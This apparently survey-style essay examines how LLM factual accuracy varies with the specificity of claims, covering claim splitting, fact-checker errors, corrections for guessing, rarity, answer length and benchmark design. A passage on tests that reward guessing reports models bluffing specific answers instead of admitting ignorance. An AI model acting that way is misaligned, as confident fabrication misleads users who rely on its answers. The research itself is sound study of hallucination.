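Showing the checker the whole answer along with the claim can make it too lenient. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on claims from answers to Japanese questions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed relatively little, but four smaller open models began to accept almost any claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it was given the claim and the deciding passage, and 93% when it was also given the question and the answer, even though it was instructed to use the answer only to work out what words like "it" referred to.

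### False and unsupported

FActScore labels a claim unsupported both when it is false and when the checker found nothing to confirm it. Many current studies, including *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), still count only "supported" claims as correct. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. For another seven, they inferred an error from what the pages left out. For example, one answer said that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other.

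The treatment of unsettled claims can change a score considerably. Niwa and colleagues had three professional annotators label claims from 170 answers by older models. Excluding claims that nobody could evaluate, the annotators found 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 that they could not settle from the available pages. Accuracy is 79% if one counts only the settled claims and 53% if one counts every unsettled claim as an error.

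This bends the profile because sources cover gist better than detail. An encyclopedia article nearly always gives a person's profession and often omits the name of a school or the size of a prize. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at both levels, and the source covers 98% of its true broad claims but only 70% of its true specific ones. The measured accuracy is then

broad: 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 88%
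specific: 0.90 × 0.70 = 63%

and a flat profile has acquired a drop of 25 points.

For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting from one subject and following the links it produced. In a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecided. Close to the starting point, where Wikipedia covered every subject, 94% were supported. Six links out, where it covered about half of the subjects, only 56% were supported, yet the refuted share fell from 2% to 1%. When they checked ten claims from an article on the annual meeting of a scholarly society against Wikipedia, four were supported and six were undecided. Five of those six were supported when they checked selected websites instead.

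The labels alone cannot establish Saeed and Razniewski's inference that the model produces no more falsehoods about obscure subjects than about famous ones. As they say elsewhere in the paper, an undecided claim may be real knowledge or a plausible invention. If a model makes up an award, for example, no web page will deny that the person won it. If the labels are accurate, the share of false claims lies somewhere between the refuted share, 1.2%, and the refuted and undecided shares combined, about 32%. Reporting such a range at each level of detail is more honest than reporting a single line, although the range will often be uncomfortably wide for specific claims.

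A longer search narrows this gap. Many checkers read only the snippets that a search engine returns. In Wan and colleagues' data, snippets averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged about 7,000. An exact figure is much less likely to appear in a snippet than the general subject is. Some details can't be checked through ordinary search at all. For example, confirming that a quotation is on page 214 requires opening the right edition of the book. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files from their evidence because long documents would have taken the annotators too much time. This was sensible, but official statistics and reports are often published as PDFs.

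### Errors by the checker

Even with good evidence the checker makes mistakes, and their effect on a profile depends on which claims they fall on. Let a be the share of claims that are really correct, m the share of true claims that the checker wrongly fails, and f the share of false claims that it wrongly passes. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − m − f)

Suppose the checker rejects 5% of true claims (m) and accepts 20% of false ones (f) at every level of detail. If true accuracy is 95% for broad claims and 60% for specific ones, measured accuracy will be 91% and 65%, so uniform errors make the drop look smaller than it is. If the checker instead rejects 2% of true broad claims and 20% of true specific ones, with f still at 20%, true accuracy of 90% at both levels will be measured as 90% for broad claims and 74% for specific ones.

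Errors are likely to be uneven. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues noticed that overly general claims matched many medical documents and wrongly passed, while true claims failed when the search found nothing relevant. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists similar faults in a small checker, which mistook shared wording for support and confused dates. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that, in tests on statistical tables, Llama 3.3 tended to call a claim false if it involved any rounding, and minor rounding explained most of the claims that another model, Qwen3, rejected.

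Checking claims against a database can also produce errors. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a check of 76 facts against Wikidata, which appeared to contradict 26 of them. In 24 of those cases, the program had looked up the wrong thing. For example, it rejected a claim about who wrote *Hamlet* because it had found the 1948 film instead of the play.

Measurements of checkers by kind of claim exist, but the kinds are seldom levels of detail:

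- Niwa and colleagues compared claims that answer the question directly with supplementary ones, giving each checker the relevant page. All six did worse on the direct answers, by 4 to 12 percentage points. Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of them and on 77% of the supplementary claims. The difference was statistically significant for three of the six models.
- Wan and colleagues compared FaStfact's labels with human ones in five sets of questions. On whether a claim was supported, not supported or irrelevant, they agreed 96% of the time for open-ended questions and advice and 87.5% for biographies. With finer labels, which separate "refuted" from "not enough evidence", agreement on biographies was only 68.7%.
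- *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, by now a very old model, misjudged 41.2% of claims stated as facts and 21.3% of opinions.

A direct answer can be broad or specific, so the first comparison cannot replace a comparison of years with full dates. The low agreement on biographies is more worrying, because so much work on accuracy and detail uses them. FaStfact's biographies received a human score of 0.522 and an automatic score of 0.677.

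A checker that gets the overall score right may still get the accuracy at each level of detail wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a much smaller model did, but the smaller model, combined with a second test, often gave a more accurate overall score because its wrong passes and wrong failures roughly cancelled out. These errors may not cancel at each level of detail, since the wrong passes may be concentrated among broad claims and the wrong failures among specific ones.

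Some checkers apply different standards to different claims by design. To save money, FaStfact accepts a claim without searching if the model that extracted it is confident enough. In an example by Wan and colleagues about Rabbi Chaim Malinowitz, it accepted the claim that he was an Orthodox rabbi this way. It searched the web for the year of his death and the name of his congregation, refuting one claim and leaving the other unresolved. All three verdicts may be right, but a profile built on them would compare broad claims accepted on a model's confidence with specific claims that needed support from web evidence.

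Splitting claims can make a checker more or less accurate. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting compound claims raised a small checker's accuracy on all five test sets, by 0.2 to 25.8 percentage points, with the largest gain on scientific claims. Liu and colleagues, who used much larger models and supplied the evidence, got slightly better results from checking short claims whole than from splitting them, probably because a strong model can handle several details at once, while every split adds a chance of error.

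### Testing whether a profile is real

The simplest test is to split the same answers again with a different method. If the drop in accuracy from broad to specific claims changes a great deal, the splitting method caused at least part of it. It also helps to delete every broad claim that a more specific claim in the same answer implies, count repeated claims once, and recalculate accuracy at each level of specificity. If the drop disappears, it came from extra claims that the splitting created.

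Readers of a study can look for the number of claims per answer and the share of sentences that yielded none. If the study doesn't report what the splitter left out, readers can't know what "broad" means in it. Researchers can test for omissions by checking whether the extracted claims together imply the original sentence, which is how *DecMetrics* (2025) measures completeness. This test works for facts within a sentence, but someone has to read the whole answer to catch missing themes that run through it.

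The evidence may be at fault when accuracy drops from broad to specific claims mainly because more claims are undecided, while the share refuted stays level. One way to test this is to add a second source, preferably a more detailed one, and count how many more claims it supports at each level. Contradictory verdicts, such as accepting a full date but rejecting its year, are another warning sign, and counting them gives a minimum error rate for the verdicts without further checking.

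To correct for the checker, a researcher needs m and f separately for each level. Hand-checking a sample of its verdicts gives a fair estimate of m, since most claims are true. False broad claims are rare, however, so f at the broad end may rest on three or four cases. It is better to plant errors: take claims known to be true, change the nationality in some and the day of the month in others, and count how many get through. The accuracy then follows from the measured figure:

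a = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f)

The most telling test is to run the whole procedure on text already known to be correct, such as short biographies that a person has checked line by line against good records. Measured accuracy should then be close to 100% at every level of detail. If it falls to 80% for dates and figures, the splitting and checking account for about 20 points of any drop measured on a chatbot's true claims.

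## Separating detail from guessing, rarity and length

Even if these checks confirm that a model gets a smaller share of its specific claims right than its broad ones, the level of detail may not be the cause. The difference may come from guessing, since a decade is easier to guess than a day. It may also come from rarity, since most texts about a person mention their profession but few give their exact date of birth. Length may matter too, because an answer may reach its details late, after the model has used up the facts it reproduces most reliably. The cause matters to anyone who relies on such answers. If it is rarity, a full date that thousands of web pages repeat should be fairly safe to copy, however specific it is.

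### Guessing

Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in a test and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)g

Let k be 0.6. When the model doesn't know when somebody was born, it picks at random from four plausible decades, or from the forty years in them:

decade: 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 70%
year: 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/40 = 61%

The model knows 60% of the answers in both cases, so luck accounts for the whole nine-point drop. Solving for k removes the luck:

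k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

This gives 60% at both levels.

The correction is accurate only if g matches how often the model's guesses are right, and guesses are rarely uniform. Suppose the model still knows 60% of the birth dates, and 55% of the people whose dates it doesn't know were born in the same decade. If it always guesses that decade, its accuracy on decades is 82%, which correcting with g = 1/4 lowers to 76%. If its best guess for the year is right 5% of the time, its accuracy on years is 62%, which correcting with g = 1/40 lowers to 61%. A researcher would conclude that the model knows 76% of the decades and 61% of the years, although it knows 60% of each.

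Measuring g is safer than assuming it. One way is to replace each name with a description, such as "an American aviator active in the 1930s", ask the model for a date of birth, and count how often the answer matches the real one at each level of detail. The description has to be too vague to identify the person, which is difficult with famous people.

Another option is to avoid facts that are easy to guess. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) built a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using a language model to screen out those that could be guessed from the preceding text. It also put each question to the model being tested eight times and required more than half of the gradable answers to be right. A model that picks one of four decades at random each time has less than a 3% chance of passing.

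However, repeating a question only exposes guesses that vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, in July, June and January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A model that always guesses the 1890s gives the same answer eight times, and when that answer is right, the guess looks like knowledge. Guessed decades are therefore more likely than guessed days to be mistaken for knowledge, which makes the drop in accuracy look larger than it is.

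The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model may have learned that someone was born in the 1890s but not the exact year, in which case k is higher for decades than for years. A study of detail should try to measure this difference in k.

### Rarity

Kalai and colleagues explain why rarely stated facts lead to errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. Their argument starts from a comparison between writing statements and judging them. A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell true ones from false ones. They prove that, apart from some correction terms,

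error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

where the judging test consists half of true statements and half of random errors. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot judge one that it has never seen, and will write wrong ones.

To estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen, they use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, then roughly a fifth of further catches will be of new species. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, indicates how many similar facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (A base model has only learned to continue text and has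 not yet had the further training that makes it a chat assistant.)

The full result is less tidy:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and is usually small in base models. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for a hundred million examples and under 8% for a million. The 20% figure therefore holds only for very large amounts of text.

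Kalai and colleagues also prove that this minimum is nearly attainable. Apart from a small term, an efficient method can keep its error rate down to

s × (1 − 1/(E + 1))

For birthdays with s at 20%, that is 19.9%. With the same s, it would be 15% if the question were only which of four decades somebody was born in. This is the guessing formula with k = 1 − s and g = 1/(E + 1). So if the training text states the decade exactly as often as the day, then under the theory the drop in accuracy from decade to day comes entirely from guessing. Rarity adds to the drop only if the text states the decade more often than the day. It usually does, because every text that gives a full date also gives the year, and many others give the year alone.

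The argument is about how often texts repeat a fact, and a very specific fact can be common. In the 2026 *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because training text repeats capitals many times. They also acknowledge that rarity doesn't explain invented references well, since models often invent them even though books and articles usually appear in many lists and web pages. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way of storing titles.

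Calderon and colleagues suggest that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact. If a model could supply the fact, they counted it as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model. They then asked about the same fact without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5.

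This is weaker evidence against Kalai and colleagues than it first seems. Other websites copy Wikipedia, so probably few of these facts appeared only once in the training text. The results show that an error about a rare fact doesn't always mean the model lacks that fact, and that the effect of rarity depends on how the model is run. Accuracy may fall less from gist to specific details when reasoning is switched on.

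Rarity can also create a drop in accuracy when a researcher combines question sets. *IUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long answers, found models less faithful on FActScore's biographies than on the LongFact questions, possibly because the biographies mostly concern lesser-known people while LongFact covers popular topics. Anyone who took specific claims from the biographies and broad claims from LongFact would probably find a drop even if detail had no effect. Rarity may also affect levels of detail unequally, since Yona and colleagues found that allowing coarser answers helped most with rare subjects.

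### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues also argue that, after a model has learned from text, the way it is tested encourages guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave a little. Developers choose between models partly on such scores. Kalai and colleagues note that a bluff is often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn", because the vaguer answer would earn nothing.

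They tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

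Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but only because it rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini answered far more questions when given the instruction, and got roughly one in eleven of the additional ones right.

Declining to answer can therefore distort an accuracy profile. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 43% of the questions it answered right, about twice o4-mini's share. If a model always names a decade but gives the day only when it is fairly sure, its days may look as accurate as its decades because it skipped the difficult cases. Researchers should count unanswered questions at each level and also run a version in which the model has to answer.

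This account works well for requested details but less well for unneeded ones, such as an exact date in a biography when the reader wanted to know what the person did. Kalai and colleagues write mainly about single questions, and suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that rule, an unneeded date could lower the score but never raise it, so a model trained to maximise the score would leave out doubtful dates.

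Other incentives may explain volunteered details better. *Nature*'s version describes one test, WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests out of ten. A fair answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6, while an answer that doesn't help the user, which may include "I don't know", earns 3 or 4. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers even when they contain errors. The explanation may also be simpler and involve no incentive. The biographies in the training text are full of dates, so a model that has learned to write biographies writes dates too.

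Changing the stated scoring doesn't stop models from guessing. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how much credit they would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often as the credit rose. But when the scoring was equivalent to losing three or nine points for each error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer nothing. Earlier training may have made guessing a habit, or the models may have overestimated their chances of being right, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

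### Length and position

Longer answers are slightly less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. Factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These drops are much smaller than the 20 or 30 points that a steep accuracy profile might show.

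They then tested three explanations, using biographies:

- **Early errors spread.** They altered the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, against 90.8% after the original opening.
- **The model loses accuracy as the text before a claim grows.** They asked for 200 words on a person's career, preceded by a section on early life. Precision in the career section was 92.5% when the earlier section had 100 words and 92.3% when it had about 400.
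- **The model runs out of reliable facts.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of facts is the main cause. This is close to saying that accuracy falls with detail, because a longer answer on one topic probably has to include finer or more obscure facts. But they didn't measure how specific the claims were, so the additional errors could come from detail, rarity or both. One of their examples also fits the explanation poorly, because the error concerns an event that the shorter answer had also dated. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dated his appointment as a chief justice to 2009, whereas the 100-word version gave February 2010.

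Most of the fall in accuracy within their biographies came between the first and second sentences. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence and 92.0% in the second, and it averaged 90.8% over everything after the first. A fall this early is more likely to reflect what the sentences contain than how much text precedes them. However, biographies often open with date of birth, a very specific claim, alongside nationality and profession. That early position could hide a drop in accuracy for dates of birth instead of creating one.

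Other reports of errors late in a text call for similar caution. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examined 1,500 image captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model that describes pictures. Of the objects mentioned in the first claim of a caption, 4.1% were not in the picture. This rose to 6.8% in the second claim, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. But captions tend to start with the most obvious object and then move to the background, which is harder to identify wherever it appears in the caption. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) also found more invented content towards the end of summaries of long documents.

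A better comparison uses the same facts in short and long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) did this with a test called SLAQ in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily visited pages and half from rarely visited ones, and had a language model write five questions on each. They put each question to 16 small models twice, once alone and once in a prompt that combined all five. For the Punic Wars, for example, the five questions covered when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, who fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed into Italy with.

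Fourteen of the 16 models were more accurate when they answered each question separately than when they answered a combined prompt. The exceptions were the two smallest, which did badly either way. In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Since the facts are the same in both conditions, neither their rarity nor their level of detail can explain why the models did worse on the combined prompts.

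The 21-point fall from the first question to the fifth is harder to interpret. A language model wrote the questions from a Wikipedia article, and they were always asked in the order it wrote them. It may have started with the best-known facts. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't report accuracy by position for questions asked alone, which would show whether the fifth questions were also harder in that condition. They also marked omitted answers as wrong, and the combined prompt asked for a clear and concise reply, so some of the late errors may be questions that a small model skipped.

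SLAQ also reports that correct and wrong answers come in streaks. After four correct answers in a row, accuracy on the next question was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers in a row, it was 24%, down from 45%. The paper interprets this as each correct answer making the next more likely to be correct, and each wrong answer making the next more likely to be wrong, but differences between topics would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right on half the topics and 10% on the other half, and no answer affects the next. After a correct answer, the topic is probably one of the easy ones, and the chance of another correct answer is 62.5%. After a wrong answer, the chance of a correct one is 25%. SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, so some streaks are inevitable. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence on whether errors spread,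 because they planted errors and watched what followed. They found almost no effect, although they tested only one model.

### A design that separates them

Detail ladders remove several of these problems at once. The marks for day, year and decade come from one answer, so neither its length nor the claim's position in it can by itself explain a drop between them. Guessing can, and so can rarity, to the extent that more texts give the year than the day. Comparisons between different facts, such as a book's theme and its date of publication, have no such protection and need the whole design:

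1. Choose facts with a reliable record and a natural ladder, such as dates and places, and add any themes or other broad claims of interest.
2. Draw equal numbers of subjects from several bands of popularity, using page views. Page views measure interest in the subject and not how often texts state the fact, so where the training text is open to search, also count how often each level of the fact appears.
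3. Ask for each fact alone, several times, in one version that allows "I don't know" and another that requires an answer.
4. Ask for the same facts in groups of five, in five different orders, so that each fact comes once in each position.
5. Repeat the grouped questions with different requested lengths, keeping the facts the same.
6. Estimate g at each level by asking for the same details with the names removed.
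7. Record omissions, refusals and errors separately.

The fourth step would settle the main doubt about SLAQ. Its 600 groups of questions already exist, and running each in five orders would take 3,000 prompts per model. Every position would then contain the same questions, so any remaining fall in accuracy could not come from differences in question difficulty. Random orders are better than moving the first question to the end each time, because they also change which question comes before which.

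The direction of the question should also stay constant. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the direction in which Wikipedia states them, but 74% in the opposite direction. "When was Earhart born?" and "Which aviator was born on July 24, 1897?" therefore don't belong in the same comparison. Rewording a question without reversing it made no detectable difference in any of their 104 statistical tests. Their grading rule is unsuitable for a study of detail because it excludes answers that are correct at a different level of detail, which such a study most needs to keep. The exclusion was sensible for their purpose and affected under 5% of answers.

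With these data, a researcher can estimate the factors together. The guessing formula connects accuracy to knowledge, and a second equation connects knowledge to everything else:

P(correct) = k + (1 − k)g
log(k / (1 − k)) = b₀ + b₁ × detail + b₂ × rarity + b₃ × position + b₄ × length + b₅ × grouped + u + v

The logarithm keeps k between 0 and 1. "Grouped" is 1 if the question came with others and 0 if it came alone, and position counts only for grouped questions. The terms u and v allow some subjects and some facts to be harder than others, so that five questions about one obscure person don't count as five independent pieces of evidence. If detail matters in its own right, b₁ will be clearly negative after accounting for the other terms. Adding a term for detail multiplied by rarity shows whether obscurity lowers k more for exact dates than for decades. A similar term can be added for detail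 multiplied by position.

The equations apply to the version in which the model must answer, since a refusal is neither knowledge nor a guess. Researchers should also report the size of b₁, not just whether it differs from zero. On a ladder, uncorrected accuracy can never be higher for the day than for the decade, so a drop alone is not a new finding.

The correction for guessing alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model gets 80% of decades and 62% of full dates right. With the names removed, it still gets 40% of the decades but only 1% of the full dates. The corrected figures are

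decade: (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 67%
full date: (0.62 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 62%

and the 18-point drop has shrunk to 5. A reader who copies a full date will still get a wrong one 38% of the time. The correction changes the explanation for the errors, but it doesn't make the answers any safer to use.

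## What the measurements show for facts recalled from memory

Models that answer from memory usually get exact details wrong more often than general ones. The size of the gap varies with the model, the subject, the kind of detail and the marking rules, so no single figure describes it. Most published measurements compare accuracy on different facts, such as dates and places, instead of marking one answer at several levels of detail.

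When a researcher does mark one answer at several levels, the drop in accuracy has a simple meaning. Call an answer a near miss if it is wrong at the fine level but right at a coarser one, like a birth date with the right year and the wrong day. Then

coarse accuracy − fine accuracy = share of answers that are near misses

How steeply accuracy falls therefore depends on what the model's errors are like, as well as on how many it makes.

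### Questions with several right answers

In 2024, Yona and colleagues published GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), one of the first attempts to grade recalled facts at several levels of detail. They started from EntityQuestions, a set of questions made by putting Wikidata facts into templates such as "Where was X born?", and added coarser acceptable answers. When the question is where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, the acceptable answers range from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. When it is who wrote *The Adding Machine*, they range from Elmer Rice to "an American playwright" to "a playwright".

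The finished set has 12,452 questions. About 20% have two acceptable answers, 60% have three and 15% have four or more. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, including birthplaces, spouses, founders, headquarters and record labels, but no dates. Yona and colleagues left out questions whose answers were already broad, such as which continent a place is on.

PaLM 2-L matched the finest answer on 49.5% of the questions and only a coarser one on 5.6%. It would be easy to conclude that accuracy hardly changes with detail, since accepting coarser answers added so little. But the marking method cannot support that conclusion, because it compares words:

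F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's answer + words in the accepted answer)

An answer counts as right if this score passes a threshold for any entry on the list. Suppose the model answers "Manchester" when asked where Fiona Lewis was born. She was born elsewhere in England, so the city is wrong but it is in the right country. However, "Manchester" shares no words with "England", so the score is zero and the answer counts as wrong at every level. It would get credit for the country only if it named the country, as "Manchester, England" does.

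PaLM 2-L therefore gave a correct answer that was coarser than the finest one 5.6% of the time. The 44.9% of answers marked wrong include both those that were wrong only in the detail and those that were wrong at every level. Accuracy would drop by about 6 points from the coarsest level to the finest if none of these errors were only in the detail, and by about 50 points if all of them were.

Matching words can also be too generous. When asked where the writer Tilly Armstrong died, a model answered "London", which matched "London Borough of Sutton" with a score of 0.40. If 0.40 is enough to count as a match, "University of Cambridge" also matches "University of Oxford", with a score of 0.67, and a wrong university earns full credit at the finest level. A better method would look up each place the model names and find the smallest region that contains both it and the right answer, which would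 identify both near misses and wrong universities.

### Combining several replies

Yona and colleagues also looked for coarse knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), has two steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words.
2. Give the replies to a language model and ask for the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

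If the replies to a question about a birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the combined answer is Germany. A majority vote would give Hamburg.

Accepting coarser answers raised DRAG's accuracy by nearly 20 points, compared with about 5 for ordinary answers. This gain is the difference between two ways of marking the same DRAG answers. The improvement over ordinary answering was smaller, as the results for PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized version of the model, show:

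| Outcome | Ordinary answer | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the finest level | 45% | 36–38% |
| Right only at a coarser level | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong | 50% | 35–37% |
| "I don't know" | none | 7% |

The finest-level figures are calculated by subtraction from the others. The total share of right answers rose from 50% to about 57%. DRAG also lost some exact answers that the model would have got right, because a single stray reply can be enough to make it name a country instead of a city. Goren and colleagues later applied the idea of falling back to a safer, less specific level to individual claims within long answers.

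Yona and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. With DRAG, accuracy at the finest level fell steeply as subjects became more obscure, but accuracy levelled off when coarser answers also counted as correct. The two measures did not diverge in this way for ordinary answers. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models had stored some information about even very rare subjects, but in less detail.

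That is plausible, though DRAG produces part of the pattern. The model's replies about obscure people vary more, so DRAG gives coarser answers about them, and a coarse answer can never be right at the finest level. Yona and colleagues point out that some of the coarse answers may also be guesses, because a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest Russia. The experiment shows that a model's replies can contain usable coarse information when each exact reply is wrong, but not how much of that information is knowledge about the particular person.

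### Finer answers and harder benchmarks

In 2026, Ellinger and colleagues used Granuscore to compare how detailed unrelated answers were, using 16,689 questions from four public benchmarks. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran one of them both with and without reasoning.

On average, the true answer had a Granuscore of 59.4 when the models were right and 45.8 when they were wrong. Lower scores mean finer answers, so the models did worse when the question required more detail. The benchmarks also differed from one another in the same direction, and those with finer answers were harder:

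| Benchmark | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | 1,047 | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA | 4,255 | 7.8% |
| SQuAD | 10,570 | 30.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 43.5% |

However, much of the difference in difficulty comes from how researchers built these benchmarks. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that they chose the questions for FACTS Parametric by putting candidates to five strong open-weight models and keeping only those that all five got wrong. Ellinger and colleagues then tested open-weight models on the remaining questions, so very low scores were likely at any level of detail. Researchers also designed SimpleQA to be difficult, and most of its questions concern obscure subjects.

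This affects the averages of 59.4 and 45.8, because they pool all four benchmarks. At the accuracies in the table, FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA supplied about 10% of the right answers but 39% of the rest. The true answers to their questions are more specific on average, so the two averages would differ even if detail made no difference to accuracy within any one benchmark. Comparing right and wrong answers separately in each benchmark would remove this problem.

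Granuscore's scores are also uncertain for many of the questions, because its training questions included no dates. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that dates make up 32.8% of the answers in SimpleQA. Ellinger and colleagues found that answer length, question length, word frequency and grammatical complexity all tracked accuracy less consistently than Granuscore did. But none of those four measures captures whether someone has already removed the easy questions.

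They also tested whether a mismatch in detail predicts failure. For each question, they subtracted the true answer's Granuscore from that of the model's reply and used the difference to separate failed replies from right ones. The AUC was 0.62, which means that, given one failed reply and one right reply, the predictor ranks the failed one as riskier 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

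The averages suggest why the signal is weak. The mismatch was about 10 points for right replies and 20 for wrong ones because the true answers were finer where the replies were wrong. The wrong replies were also slightly finer than the right ones, at 66.0 against 69.6, which reduced the mismatch. Calculating the mismatch requires the true answer, so a reader who doesn't have it can't use the mismatch as a warning.

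### Error rates by kind of fact

Comparing dates with places avoids the need for a common scale of detail. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, built a collection that links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in Wikipedia. They sampled 2,000 facts, 500 each of four kinds, and turned them into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" GPT-4o gave these answers from memory for the English part of the sample:

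| Kind of fact | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.4% |
| Relations between people or organisations | 31.7% | 65.8% | 2.5% |
| Quantities (measurements) | 16.5% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Places | 12.8% | 84.8% | 2.4% |
| Overall | 22.4% | 74.9% | 2.5% |

GPT-4o was wrong about dates more than two and a half times as often as about places. If the four kinds of fact had equal numbers of English questions, the average would be 23.8% wrong, so either the overall figure is slightly off or the numbers were uneven. The 2,000 facts covered three groups of languages. If the facts were split evenly among them, the English figures come from about 167 questions per kind, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points for dates and 5 for places. The gap between dates and places is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between dates and relations and between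 quantities and places could be.

The table shows that some kinds of fact are riskier than others, but it does not show that detail is the reason. The difference between dates and places is consistent with that explanation, since a full date of birth fits far fewer people than a birthplace usually does, but places are also easier to guess. Quantities and relations fit the explanation less well. A measurement can be as exact as a date, yet GPT-4o was wrong about quantities only half as often as about dates. Relations contain no figures, yet it did almost as badly on them as on dates.

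Error rates varied as much between the language groups as between the kinds of fact. Shen and colleagues grouped languages by the size of their Wikipedias. For GPT-4o, the share of wrong answers rose from 22.4% in the group with the largest Wikipedias to 35.7% and 44.1% in the other two. For Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it rose from 27.8% to 39.2% and 48.3%. The questions were apparently all in English, so the groups probably differ in how well known their subjects are. Answers about places in the hardest group could easily be wrong more often than answers about dates in the easiest.

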